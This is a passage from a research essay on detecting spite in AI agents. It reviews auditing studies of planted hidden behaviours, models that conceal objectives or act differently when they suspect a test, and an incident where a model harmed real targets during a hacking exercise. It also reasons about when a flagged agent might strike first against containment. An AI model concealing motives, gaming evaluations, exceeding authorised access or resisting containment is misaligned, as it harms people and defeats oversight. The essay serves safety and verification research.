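The claim that an agent is not spiteful covers every situation the agent might meet, so no number of harmless acts can prove it, though one clear act of spite would disprove it. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that leak secrets, between finding one prompt that causes a leak and certifying that the probability of a leak stays within a limit for every prompt in a stated range.

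Random testing can show only that bad responses are rare. If an inspector tries n random prompts and finds no bad response, it can be 99% confident that the rate of bad responses is below

1 − 0.01^(1/n).

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies this formula to AI models that might behave differently from the version an inspector approved. Fifty prompts give a limit of about 9%. A limit of one in a million would take about 4.6 million prompts, and even then the limit would hold only if the test prompts resembled the situations the agent later met. For example, a vengeful agent might respond only to a particular grievance that the inspector's tests didn't include.

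No limit on conduct would settle the agent's motive either, since punishment meant only to deter can look just like spite.

The two sides therefore have to agree on a narrower claim that they can check. They might verify that no stage of training selected the agent for its score relative to rivals. Or they might freeze the agent, then choose 1,000 games and check that it never gave up points just to reduce another player's score. Fairness, which can be just as hard to define, offers a precedent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that proves a developer trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, while keeping the tree and the training data confidential.

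But an agent could satisfy any of these narrower claims and still be spiteful. Reporting only the verdict also makes it harder to notice that a claim was poorly chosen, because an inspector with full access might find a warning sign that the claim didn't cover.

### What repeated verdicts give away

Even a yes-or-no answer conveys information. In the war example, one question, whether the weak point is at the first location, reveals where it is. With seven questions, an opponent can find the smallest share of a prize that the target would accept, to within one percentage point, because each answer halves the remaining range.

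Rowstron therefore limits the number of questions. Each answer is one of four options and conveys at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. This figure is a theoretical maximum, not a measurement of what the prototype leaked. It is far too little to reconstruct a model's weights, but a target's most important secret may be much smaller than its weights. The limit also applies only to a single session, so a verifier that could ask for a 256-bit secret key one bit at a time would have it after seven sessions.

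Agreeing on the questions in advance would prevent most of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal in which one country writes a classifier (a program that sorts a model's inputs and outputs) and another country runs it. The classifier can report only "permitted" or "not permitted". Flagged material can then go to a multinational committee for closer inspection. If the same procedure were used to detect spite, a false alarm would expose a benign agent to a thorough inspection.

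Information can also leak through the time an answer takes. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but did not implement this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly describes padding the time for zero-knowledge proofs to a fixed length in some runs.

Even narrow verdicts can leak information when an opponent combines them with other data, so Daley wants a technical body to test how much a system leaks in that case and under repeated questioning. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show that leaks can be filtered out of a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

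A harm-seeker can also learn from repeated verdicts which disguises work. Suppose a test catches 80% of harm-seekers and one of them submits ten altered versions of itself. If the test's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one version will pass. A target can limit the number of attempts, but only if it can tell that all ten versions came from the same source.

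## Whether harmful motives can be read from a model's internals

A sealed auditor can return the verdict "no spite found" only if it has a test that detects spite when it is present. The arguments so far have mostly assumed a hit rate for such a test and worked out the consequences. Researchers have recently come closer to measuring one, usually by giving a language model a hidden trait and checking whether an auditor can find it. In most of these experiments, examining the model's internals helped less than questioning it well. None of the experiments tested whether an auditor could find spite that a model had acquired by accident.

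### What a test for spite has to distinguish

Several harmless things can look like a wish to harm. An agent may be ready to punish because punishment deters cheating. It may represent malice without having any, as when it reads a threatening email or works out what an enemy might do. Or it may be playing a role a prompt assigned it, such as the villain in a story.

Deterrence is the hardest of these to rule out, because punishment is sometimes the right response. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI agents to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, so any test has to distinguish justified punishment from spite. The group says researchers still need to settle what counts as strong evidence of spite, and suggests examining the reasoning behind an agent's punishments.

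The utility function from the first section gives one way to separate the two. Suppose that punishing a cheat costs the punisher c, takes h from the cheat, and later brings the punisher d because others behave better. An agent that cares only about its own payoff punishes when d > c. A spiteful agent punishes when

d + αh > c.

If d is large, both agents punish and the tester learns nothing. If the encounter is secret and final, d is zero, and only an agent with α above c/h will punish. For example, if c is 1 and h is 3, an agent that punishes in secret has an α above one-third.

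This test can still go wrong, because an agent may have learned to punish cheats as a fixed rule, without weighing the benefits each time. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how training could produce an excessively harsh rule. If agents learn to cooperate under the threat of permanent retaliation, nobody cheats, so nobody carries out the threat and training never corrects it. Such an agent might punish in a secret final round even though it doesn't value the harm. People are hard to classify too. The Center cites a 2019 review which found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

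The difference matters to a target because a vengeful agent might go looking for someone to punish, while an agent following a rule has no reason to.

### Finding behaviours that researchers planted

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviours. The researchers made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and gave each model one of 14 behaviours. These included constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions.

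An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Each used another AI model to write many varied prompts, then collected the test model's responses in an unusual format. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the test model continued a piece of raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the opening words of the model's answer.

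Tools that read or altered the model's internals did better than ordinary chat on only some of the models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Even on the models where these tools helped most, the best questioning tools did better.

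In some cases the investigator had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into patterns that people can label, picked out a pattern for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but this often made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. If a target used this tool to look for spite, benign agents might falsely confess to it.

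The model that praised only Anthropic researchers is closest in structure to an agent with group-specific spite, because it behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internals tools helped expose it. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which the investigator followed as a clue. After the milder training against confession, this method worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar method might reveal whom a vengeful agent resents, if its training left a comparable trace.

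These success rates provide little information about false alarms, because there was something to find in every model and the investigator could be wrong nine times and still succeed. A target that inspects mostly benign agents also needs to know how often the same tools would detect spite in an agent that has none.

Questioning may also have done well in *AuditBench* because many of the models revealed their hidden behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance how much each model would reveal. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model was given ten facts, such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on, and decided whether to violate a safety policy. Each rule used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their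 real rule, a third to give a false explanation that cited other facts, and a third to give no explanation.

An auditor saw ten of a model's answers and at most one kind of extra information, and then had to predict the model's other answers. Its average accuracy was as follows:

| Information given to the auditor | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
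| Answers and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input affected the model's answer. It was the best tool when the model gave no explanation or a false one, but a truthful explanation helped more. Most other internals tools added nothing. When the rules used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not much better than guessing.

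Internals helped more when the auditor had fewer sample answers. With three instead of ten, relevance patching was about 10 points more accurate than the answers alone, provided the model gave no explanation or a false one. This could matter to a target that can question an unfamiliar agent only a few times.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internals tool can add. Let I be the information its output carries about the model's next answer, beyond what the auditor already knows from earlier answers and explanations. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most

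√(I/2),

with I measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If questioning has already revealed everything relevant, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. A study that compares an internals tool with poor questioning can therefore make the tool look better than it is.

The tools that failed seem to have shown what the model was representing rather than what it was using to decide. One of them, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. Its scores depended mostly on which fact was involved. Whether the hidden rule used that fact explained only an additional 2% or so of the variation in scores, compared with about 56% for relevance patching.

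An inspector looking for spite faces the same problem. Learning that the idea of revenge is active in an agent doesn't help much, because almost any agent that thinks about conflict will represent revenge. The inspector needs to know whether the other side's loss changes what the agent does. In the secret-punishment test, relevance patching might show whether the decision to punish depended on the harm to the cheat or on the chance of meeting again. This use is speculative, and Zhong and colleagues tested the tool only on a small model with simple rules and clearly labelled facts.

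### Whether the test models are good stand-ins

In AI research, a model organism is a model with a deliberately planted trait. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the way researchers plant a trait affects how easy it is to find. Many of the *Pando* models had deteriorated during training, keeping about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality and only 47% of its score for natural-looking written reasoning.

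Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with the same hidden rules but a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The models that recovered most of their general ability also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. So the logit lens may have performed poorly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged.

But healthier models weren't always easier to read. Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased medical answers depending on a patient's gender, age or race, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. The auditor started with ten examples of biased answers, questioned the model, and could also use three tools for examining its internals. All three tools helped with racial bias, but one made the auditor less successful on age bias. Models with a racial bias showed more signs of it in their internals when they had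 kept more medical skill, while models with a gender bias showed fewer signs when they had kept more of their chat ability.

Questioning alone was more successful with models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. This makes questioning less promising for detecting a harm-seeker, which would have strong reason to leave its motive out. Wang and colleagues note that their results are correlations and don't show that a model's general condition affects how visible its bias is.

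Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be too easy to audit, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a small part of a model. Other test models may be too hard to read with some tools because their general abilities are damaged. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger in spiteful models, so the hit rates in these studies could be higher or lower than they would be for real harm-seekers.

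### Reading malice and generosity

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied a motive much closer to spite. In their story, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place, and reports it. People who read the story attribute some of the doctor's decision to a wish to harm or embarrass the colleague, but language models attribute almost none of the decision to that wish. Wu and Shi wanted to know whether models fail to represent this malice or represent it and don't report it.

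They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that each estimate one property from a model's internal activity, on short texts that stated why somebody had acted. They then compared the probe's reading with the model's own rating of the doctor's motive. They put both on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

Gemma 4 12B did not seem to be hiding any intent to harm. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the internal reading for intent to harm was 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02. When he went to the authorities, the figures were 0.16 and 0.01. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the model exaggerated good motives. When the doctor reported within the clinic, the internal reading for concern for others was 0.05 and the model's rating was 0.79.

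So the probe added little on malice, though it revealed inflated ratings of virtue. Asking the model was sometimes more sensitive than probing it. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading barely changed.

Free answers were less informative. When people explained in their own words why a character in a similar story had acted as they did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's. Once the story gave the character a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%. An inspector who waits for a model to mention malice may therefore underestimate how readily it attributes actions to malice when given a reason.

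All of these readings concern a motive that the model attributes to a fictional doctor, not a motive of its own. When the story stated that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. The probe might therefore react to a benign agent that is thinking about a possible attacker, as a nervous target would during a mutual inspection.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) suggests that an agent's own motives might be distinguishable from those it attributes to others. Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, respond to 50 moral dilemmas in altruistic and non-altruistic ways. They took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets of responses as a persona vector for altruism. They built a second vector for how altruistic the model expected others to be, and it was partly distinct from the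 first.

Adding the altruism vector to the model's internal activity raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55 in a game where it could give away any part of $100. But subtracting the vector did not reliably make the model more selfish, and strong subtraction made its offers more generous in two games. The model's internal readings were also about the same with an instruction to be selfish as with no instruction. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model.

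If they are right, a low reading for altruism is weak evidence of selfishness and even weaker evidence of spite. An inspector would need a vector for spite, which Sun and Zhang did not build. Their method draws on work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who built vectors for several traits, including one they called "evil". That trait is closer to spite, but an evil character in a story may be cruel, greedy or just rude to everyone, while a spiteful agent may be polite and cooperative until it meets someone it wants to harm.

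Sun and Zhang's results with a forgiveness vector show the risk of judging an agent by its language. Adding the vector made the model sound more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. In a game about trusting a partner who had previously betrayed it, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending smaller sums. Watching its choices was more informative than reading its explanations, but the study did not test whether reading its internals would have predicted the choices better than either.

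*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to studying a hidden wish to harm. Amram told the language model Olmo 3 7B, in a hidden instruction, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but that the situation offered no opportunity, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked at all suspicious.

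The test used the base model, the version of Olmo from before its training as an assistant. For each remaining answer x to a question q, Amram calculated how much more likely the base model found the answer when a description said that the assistant was secretly harmful:

Λ = log P(x | secretly harmful, q) − log P(x | ordinary, q).

One answer reveals very little, so Amram added up Λ over 30 answers. The total was higher for the secretly harmful assistant than for an ordinary one in 94% of comparisons. When Amram instead asked GPT-4.1 to judge which assistant had written the answers, the equivalent figure was 48%, about the same as guessing. The assistant version of Olmo did worse, at 36%.

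The method needs only the agent's answers, so the agent does not have to reveal its weights. It also worked when Amram used a base model from a different family. But the inspector has to describe the suspected motive in advance, and the signal disappeared when the model produced sequences of numbers instead of advice.

A bigger limitation is that the model was following an instruction to play a character. When Amram gave it separate prompts that did offer an opportunity to cause harm, it caused harm no more often than the ordinary version. The test therefore identified a model that had a malicious role but behaved well. Whether that was an early warning or a false alarm depends on whether the character would ever act, which the experiment can't determine.

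### Watching choices and asking directly

The closest thing to a spite test on deployed models is Ramamoorthy and colleagues' study of envy-like choices, which did not examine the models' internals. Most of the models answered no when asked directly whether they were envious, but several changed their choices when told how a competitor was doing, so their behavior was more revealing than their answers.

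Even so, the choices are hard to interpret, because the same choice could come from spite, a wish to win, or a dislike of being behind. In one game, a model could take 5 points and give its peer 7, or take 4 and give its peer 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose the second option, which requires an α of more than one-fifth under the utility function used earlier. Claude described the choice as positive-sum, although it produced 6 points in total and the alternative would have produced 12. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe as cooperative, reliably chose the same option and explained it in terms of fairness.

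In another case, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move. This was the last choice in the game, so deterring the opponent would have gained it nothing, though the model may not have known the game was ending. It may also have been trying to win.

Models answering the study's questionnaires may be playing a role. In response to a statement about a rival model being more intelligent, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "the audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating". It may have been reporting a motive, but it could as easily have been giving the kind of answer that a question about envy prompts. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have.

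Training can make a model's answers about itself more reliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model sometimes gave a wrong answer but always told the truth when asked about it. They then gave both the original and the fine-tuned model a task with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told them to keep the objective confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

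This is a much larger improvement than any internals tool achieved in *AuditBench* or *Pando*, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat what it had read, but a motive acquired in training might not exist in words anywhere. Questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. To use this method, a target would need permission to retrain a copy of the other agent, which is very deep access.

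### When a model suspects a test

Watching what an agent does is less useful if the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before their release. Its tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

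A rough calculation shows how much suspicion of a test could matter. Suppose a harm-seeker suspects a test in 95% of scenarios, always behaves well in those, and attacks in half of the rest. It will then attack in only 2.5% of all scenarios, and it has a 28% chance of getting through 50 independent scenarios without attacking. If benign agents always pass, 50 clean results reduce the odds that an agent is a harm-seeker by a factor of only about 3.5. A harm-seeker that never suspected a test would almost certainly attack within the first ten scenarios.

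This is close to a worst case, because a model that considers that it may be in a test may dismiss the idea, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic has tried to measure whether suspicion affects what its models do (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). An investigator with tools for reading internals reviewed transcripts of audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

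That information matters because a model that becomes more careful during a test is far more worrying than one that only changes its wording. Still, internals may currently be most useful to an inspector for detecting that a model suspects a test. A model can suspect one without writing it down, and a reading of its internals might show which clean results the inspector should discount, even if it reveals nothing about spite.

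A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

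AISI researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

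The model's task was to retrieve data, so nothing here suggests that it valued the harm. It seems to have been willing to harm people in pursuit of another goal. An inspector who looked only at the damage could easily mistake this for spite. A target can often satisfy such an agent by letting it reach its goal another way. The case also counts against relying on a model's written reasoning, because a direct question sometimes produced a more accurate answer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

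### Planted traits and motives that arise in training

No published study seems to have looked for spite inside a deployed model, though developers don't publish every test they run. Outsiders usually can't run such a test. Wu and Shi, for example, collected ratings of the doctor's motives from four recent Claude models but had no access to the models' internals. In 2023 the Center on Long-Term Risk still listed concrete tests for spite as future work and said it would consider using interpretability tools on the question if they became available to it.

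The studies of hidden traits can't fill this gap, because the researchers planted the traits themselves. This lets them check an auditor's answer, but it also means someone could describe the trait in a sentence before the test began. Spite that emerged from years of competitive training might have no such description. It might be mixed with ordinary ambition, spread across much of the model, or directed only at agents that have done a particular thing.

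The test models also had no reason of their own to hide anything. In *AuditBench* they kept quiet because the researchers had trained them to, and in *Spilling the Beans* because they were instructed to. A harm-seeker would conceal its motive because revealing it would take away its chance to do harm, and it could adapt its concealment to whoever was asking. *AuditBench* gives some indication of how much this might matter. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had planted them and how strongly they had trained the models not to confess.

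However, real spite might be easier to find than a planted quirk. An agent that strongly wants to harm others has to recognise opportunities, compare them and plan around them, so the motive should affect many of its decisions. A taste for flattery or a bias about drug doses need not involve any planning. This is a reasonable hope, but none of the experiments tests it.

A convincing test would have to produce spite in a model without describing spite to it, perhaps through the competitive games suggested in the first section. It would also need benign agents for comparison, including some that punish only to deter, some playing villains, and some thinking about an enemy. The auditors would not know which agents were which, and would have to report false alarms as well as hits. They would have to compare reading internals with the best available questioning, since ordinary chat is too weak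 a baseline. Until someone runs such a test, a target that wants a hit rate for spite has to use one from experiments on flattery, hidden rules and biased medical advice.

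## What a target should do when an inspection flags an agent

A target with a working test for spite still has to decide how to respond when an agent fails it. The right response depends on how likely the flag is to be correct and on what the agent will do once it knows it has been flagged. Some responses could start the war the target hoped to avoid.

### How much a flag proves

Suppose that 2% of the agents a target may meet are harm-seekers, and that a test flags 90% of harm-seekers and 5% of benign agents. Nobody has measured these rates for spite. Among 1,000 agents, the test flags 18 of the 20 harm-seekers and 49 of the 980 benign agents. The probability that a flagged agent is a harm-seeker is therefore 18/67, or about 27%. For an agent that passes, the probability is about 0.2%.

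A second flag from a test with the same rates would raise the probability to 87%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. If the first test flagged a benign agent because the agent was thinking about an attacker, a similar test would probably flag it again. After reading an agent's internals, the target would learn more from a quite different test, such as the secret-punishment test.

A better test can produce less convincing flags. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues this about arms control. An inspector has more reason to trust suspicious evidence from a reliable system, but also more reason to doubt that the other side is cheating, because a reliable system deters cheating. A good test can't stop an agent from being a harm-seeker, but it might discourage harm-seekers from applying to the platform. If the hit rate rises to 95% and the false-alarm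 rate falls to 2%, while the share of harm-seekers among applicants drops to 0.5%, a flag is right only 19% of the time. But only one applicant in 4,000 is a harm-seeker that gets through, compared with one in 500 before. A target that judged the two tests by how often their flags were right would therefore choose the worse test.

### Exclusion, containment and pre-emption

A target can exclude a flagged agent by refusing it trade, access and cooperation. It can contain the agent by letting it run while limiting its computing power, connections and ability to copy itself. Or it can pre-empt an attack by disabling or destroying the agent.

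The payoffs below are invented, on a scale where a harm-seeker's attack costs the target 100. If a response saves s against a harm-seeker and loses l against a benign agent, it beats doing nothing when the probability p that the agent is a harm-seeker exceeds

l/(s + l).

| Response | Saved if harm-seeker | Lost if benign | Beats doing nothing | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 80 | 2 | above 2.4% | 2.4% to 50% |
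| Containment | 88 | 10 | above 10% | 50% to 88% |
| Pre-emption | 95 | 60 | above 39% | above 88% |

If a flagged agent has a 27% chance of being harm-seeking, exclusion gains the target 20 on average and containment gains 16. Pre-emption loses 18, so destroying every flagged agent would be worse than ignoring the flags. Even if containment were unavailable, pre-emption would beat exclusion only if that chance were above 79%, because it saves 15 more than exclusion against a harm-seeking agent but loses 58 more against a benign one.

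Exclusion also lets the target correct a mistake by retesting the agent, which it can't do after destroying it. A flagged agent that passes a second, independent test still has a 3.7% chance of being a harm-seeker, which is slightly too high for the target to readmit it under these payoffs. Passing a third test lowers the chance to 0.4%, which is low enough.

These rankings depend on what the target can do. Exclusion requires somewhere to exclude the agent from, such as a platform or a trading network, and it works only if the agent can't do harm from outside. If exclusion stopped only half as much harm, saving 40 instead of 80, containment would be the better choice above 14%, and a single flag would justify it. But containment requires control of the machines the agent runs on, or the cooperation of whoever controls them, for as long as the agent exists. Pre-emption has to reach every copy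 of the agent. A strong agent that can attack from outside a platform is probably also hard to contain, so the target may have no good option against the agents it most needs to stop.

The target's response should also depend on the kind of harm-seeker. Most spiteful agents will accept some deal, so the target might do better to offer one and monitor the agent's conduct. A deal won't work with an agent that values fighting enough. With a vengeful agent, the first priority is not to wrong it, and the agent might regard exclusion as a wrong. If the inspection result is only "spite found", the target has to guess which kind of agent it faces.

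### When a flagged agent strikes first

Containment would weaken the flagged agent, and an agent that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's theory of war, with the target as the rising power. The table leaves this out because it assumes the agent will wait for the target to act.

In the bargaining model from the first section, the target's best later offer rises with the agent's chance of winning. If waiting would get the agent only that offer, it will fight now when containment would cut its chance of winning by more than the width of the bargaining range. With costs of 0.1 on each side, that width is 0.20 for an ordinary agent and 0.05 for a spiteful one with α = 3. Containment that cut the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2 would therefore give both kinds of agent a reason to attack, so containing a benign agent after a false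 alarm can cause it to attack.

Promising to stop at containment may not help. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers some causes of war especially likely between AIs and humans. One is a shift in power, which is likely mainly because AI capabilities may grow suddenly. Another is a lack of limits that both sides would recognise and respect. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or stay behind a border, but an AI system may have neither cities nor borders. A contained agent might therefore struggle to tell containment from the first stage of its destruction.

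Even a fairly small risk of a first strike can make exclusion the better response. If there is more than a 9% chance that the agent learns of the plan and attacks before containment is in place, containment saves less than exclusion if the agent is harm-seeking and still loses more if it is benign. The threshold for pre-emption is about 16%. Both figures assume that exclusion does not provoke the agent, which may be false if the agent depends on the platform to keep running.

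Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational sides that both prefer peace could attack only because each fears the other's fear. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives each side 1 for peace and 0 if both attack. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it should not, perhaps because it really prefers to. Holding back against such an opponent is worth (1 − P) − Ph on average, and attacking it is worth (1 − P)h. Attacking is better once

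P > 1 − h.

The opponent can work this out too, so it also attacks and both get 0. Below the limit, neither side chooses to attack, and worrying that the other side fears it doesn't give either side a reason to.

An inspection result can push a target's estimate of the chance that an agent is a harm-seeker above this limit, which is 20% if h is 0.8. A target that puts the chance at 2% will hold back. If a flag that both sides can see raises it to 27%, the target has reason to attack and the agent has reason to attack first, even though the agent is probably benign.

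Schelling's remedy is for the potential victim to be visibly unable to launch a surprise attack of its own, which may make both sides safer. Such a target gains nothing by attacking, so a benign agent that sees this has no need to strike first, and the target's average payoff is 0.51 instead of 0. Mutual inspection could make the inability believable. It would also expose the opposite policy. An agent that found a rule in the target's code to destroy anything the target flags would know that a positive result meant its own destruction.

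Two agents that both follow such a rule are dangerous to each other even if both are benign. With a false-alarm rate of 5% on each side and independent errors, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one attacks by mistake. Schelling compares a similar problem to two armed watchmen patrolling the same building, each ready to shoot in case the other is a burglar. A side that fears attack will accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks, which gives the other side more to fear. In Schelling's symmetrical case, where both must have the same system and are equally likely to attack deliberately, they do best with no warning system. That result applies to warnings that trigger an attack, not to warnings that lead only to exclusion.

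### How a few aggressive agents can make everyone fight

Fear can also spread among agents that nobody has flagged. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) discuss Hobbes's argument that a few people who enjoy conquest force everyone else to be aggressive in self-defence. In their model, two players each choose whether to attack, and neither knows how much the other dislikes attacking.

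For example, suppose a player gains 1 by attacking a peaceful player and loses 12 by staying peaceful when the other attacks. Attackers also bear a penalty, which varies evenly between 0 and 10 across the population. The 10% of players with a penalty below 1 attack whatever they expect the other player to do. This 10% risk of being attacked makes attacking worthwhile for anyone with a penalty below 2.1, so 21% attack. The higher risk leads more players to attack, and the share rises to 33%, 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally everyone. If peaceful players lost 8 instead of 12 when attacked, the share would stop rising at one-third.

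This seems a strong argument for inspection, because nine-tenths of these players would live in peace if they could trust one another. But a test that misses some aggressive players might not be enough. When even the most peaceful player fears being attacked more than it dislikes attacking, as in the example with 12, everyone attacks no matter how small the aggressive minority is. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies the same danger in an arms race where, with probability close to one, both sides would rather not arm.

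However, removing a middle group can break the chain, because it needs players at every level of aggressiveness. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk alone can sometimes do this. In one equilibrium, the fairly aggressive players admit it, because they care more about knowing what the other side will do than about seeming harmless. Those who still claim to be peaceful are then either peaceful or very aggressive. If the very aggressive are rare enough, peaceful players can risk trusting each other. An inspection that reliably identified the middle group could have the same effect, even if it missed the worst harm-seekers.

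A harm-seeker could use flags to start a war between others. Baliga and Sjöström model a provocateur who benefits from aggression and can only make public statements. Its hawkish statements make both sides more likely to attack because each expects the other to react, even though both know what the provocateur wants. An agent that values conflict and could publish accusations of spite might do the same to two benign agents. A target should therefore check who produced a flag before acting on it, and tell the accused agent that it is checking.

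A reassuring statement may achieve little when moving first is an advantage. Baliga and Sjöström recall that Russia's mobilisation in 1914 led Germany to attack France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany. Germany's plan depended on defeating France within six weeks, before Russia had fully mobilised, so waiting to see whether the assurances were true would have ruined it. AI agents that can attack within minutes might leave each other even less time to check.

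### When visible spite pays

A target that identifies a spiteful agent sometimes gives in to it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. Suppose each gets 3 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

Suppose one driver has the spiteful utility function used earlier. If the other driver yields, the spiteful driver always prefers to dare. If the other driver dares, the spiteful driver gets 0 from a clash and 1 − 4α from yielding, so it prefers the clash when α is above 0.25. With α above 0.25, it therefore dares whatever the other driver does. A target that can see this does best to yield, and gets 1.

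Detecting a spiteful agent helps the target. Two ordinary agents with no way to coordinate will each yield half the time and average 2. A target that treated a spiteful agent the same way would average 0.5, and detection raises that to 1. But detection also raises the spiteful agent's payoff from 2 to 4. If agents that earn more become more common, visibly spiteful agents will spread until they make up two-thirds of the population, and the average payoff will fall from 2 to 1.33.

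The result is very different if the target can leave. It will walk away from a visibly spiteful agent if it has an alternative worth more than 1. If that agent then gets nothing, spite becomes a disadvantage and dies out, as in the models where agents choose their partners. A target that cannot leave could try to become visibly stubborn itself, and Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might modify its goals to resist blackmail as well as to engage in it. But two visibly stubborn agents will clash and get 0.

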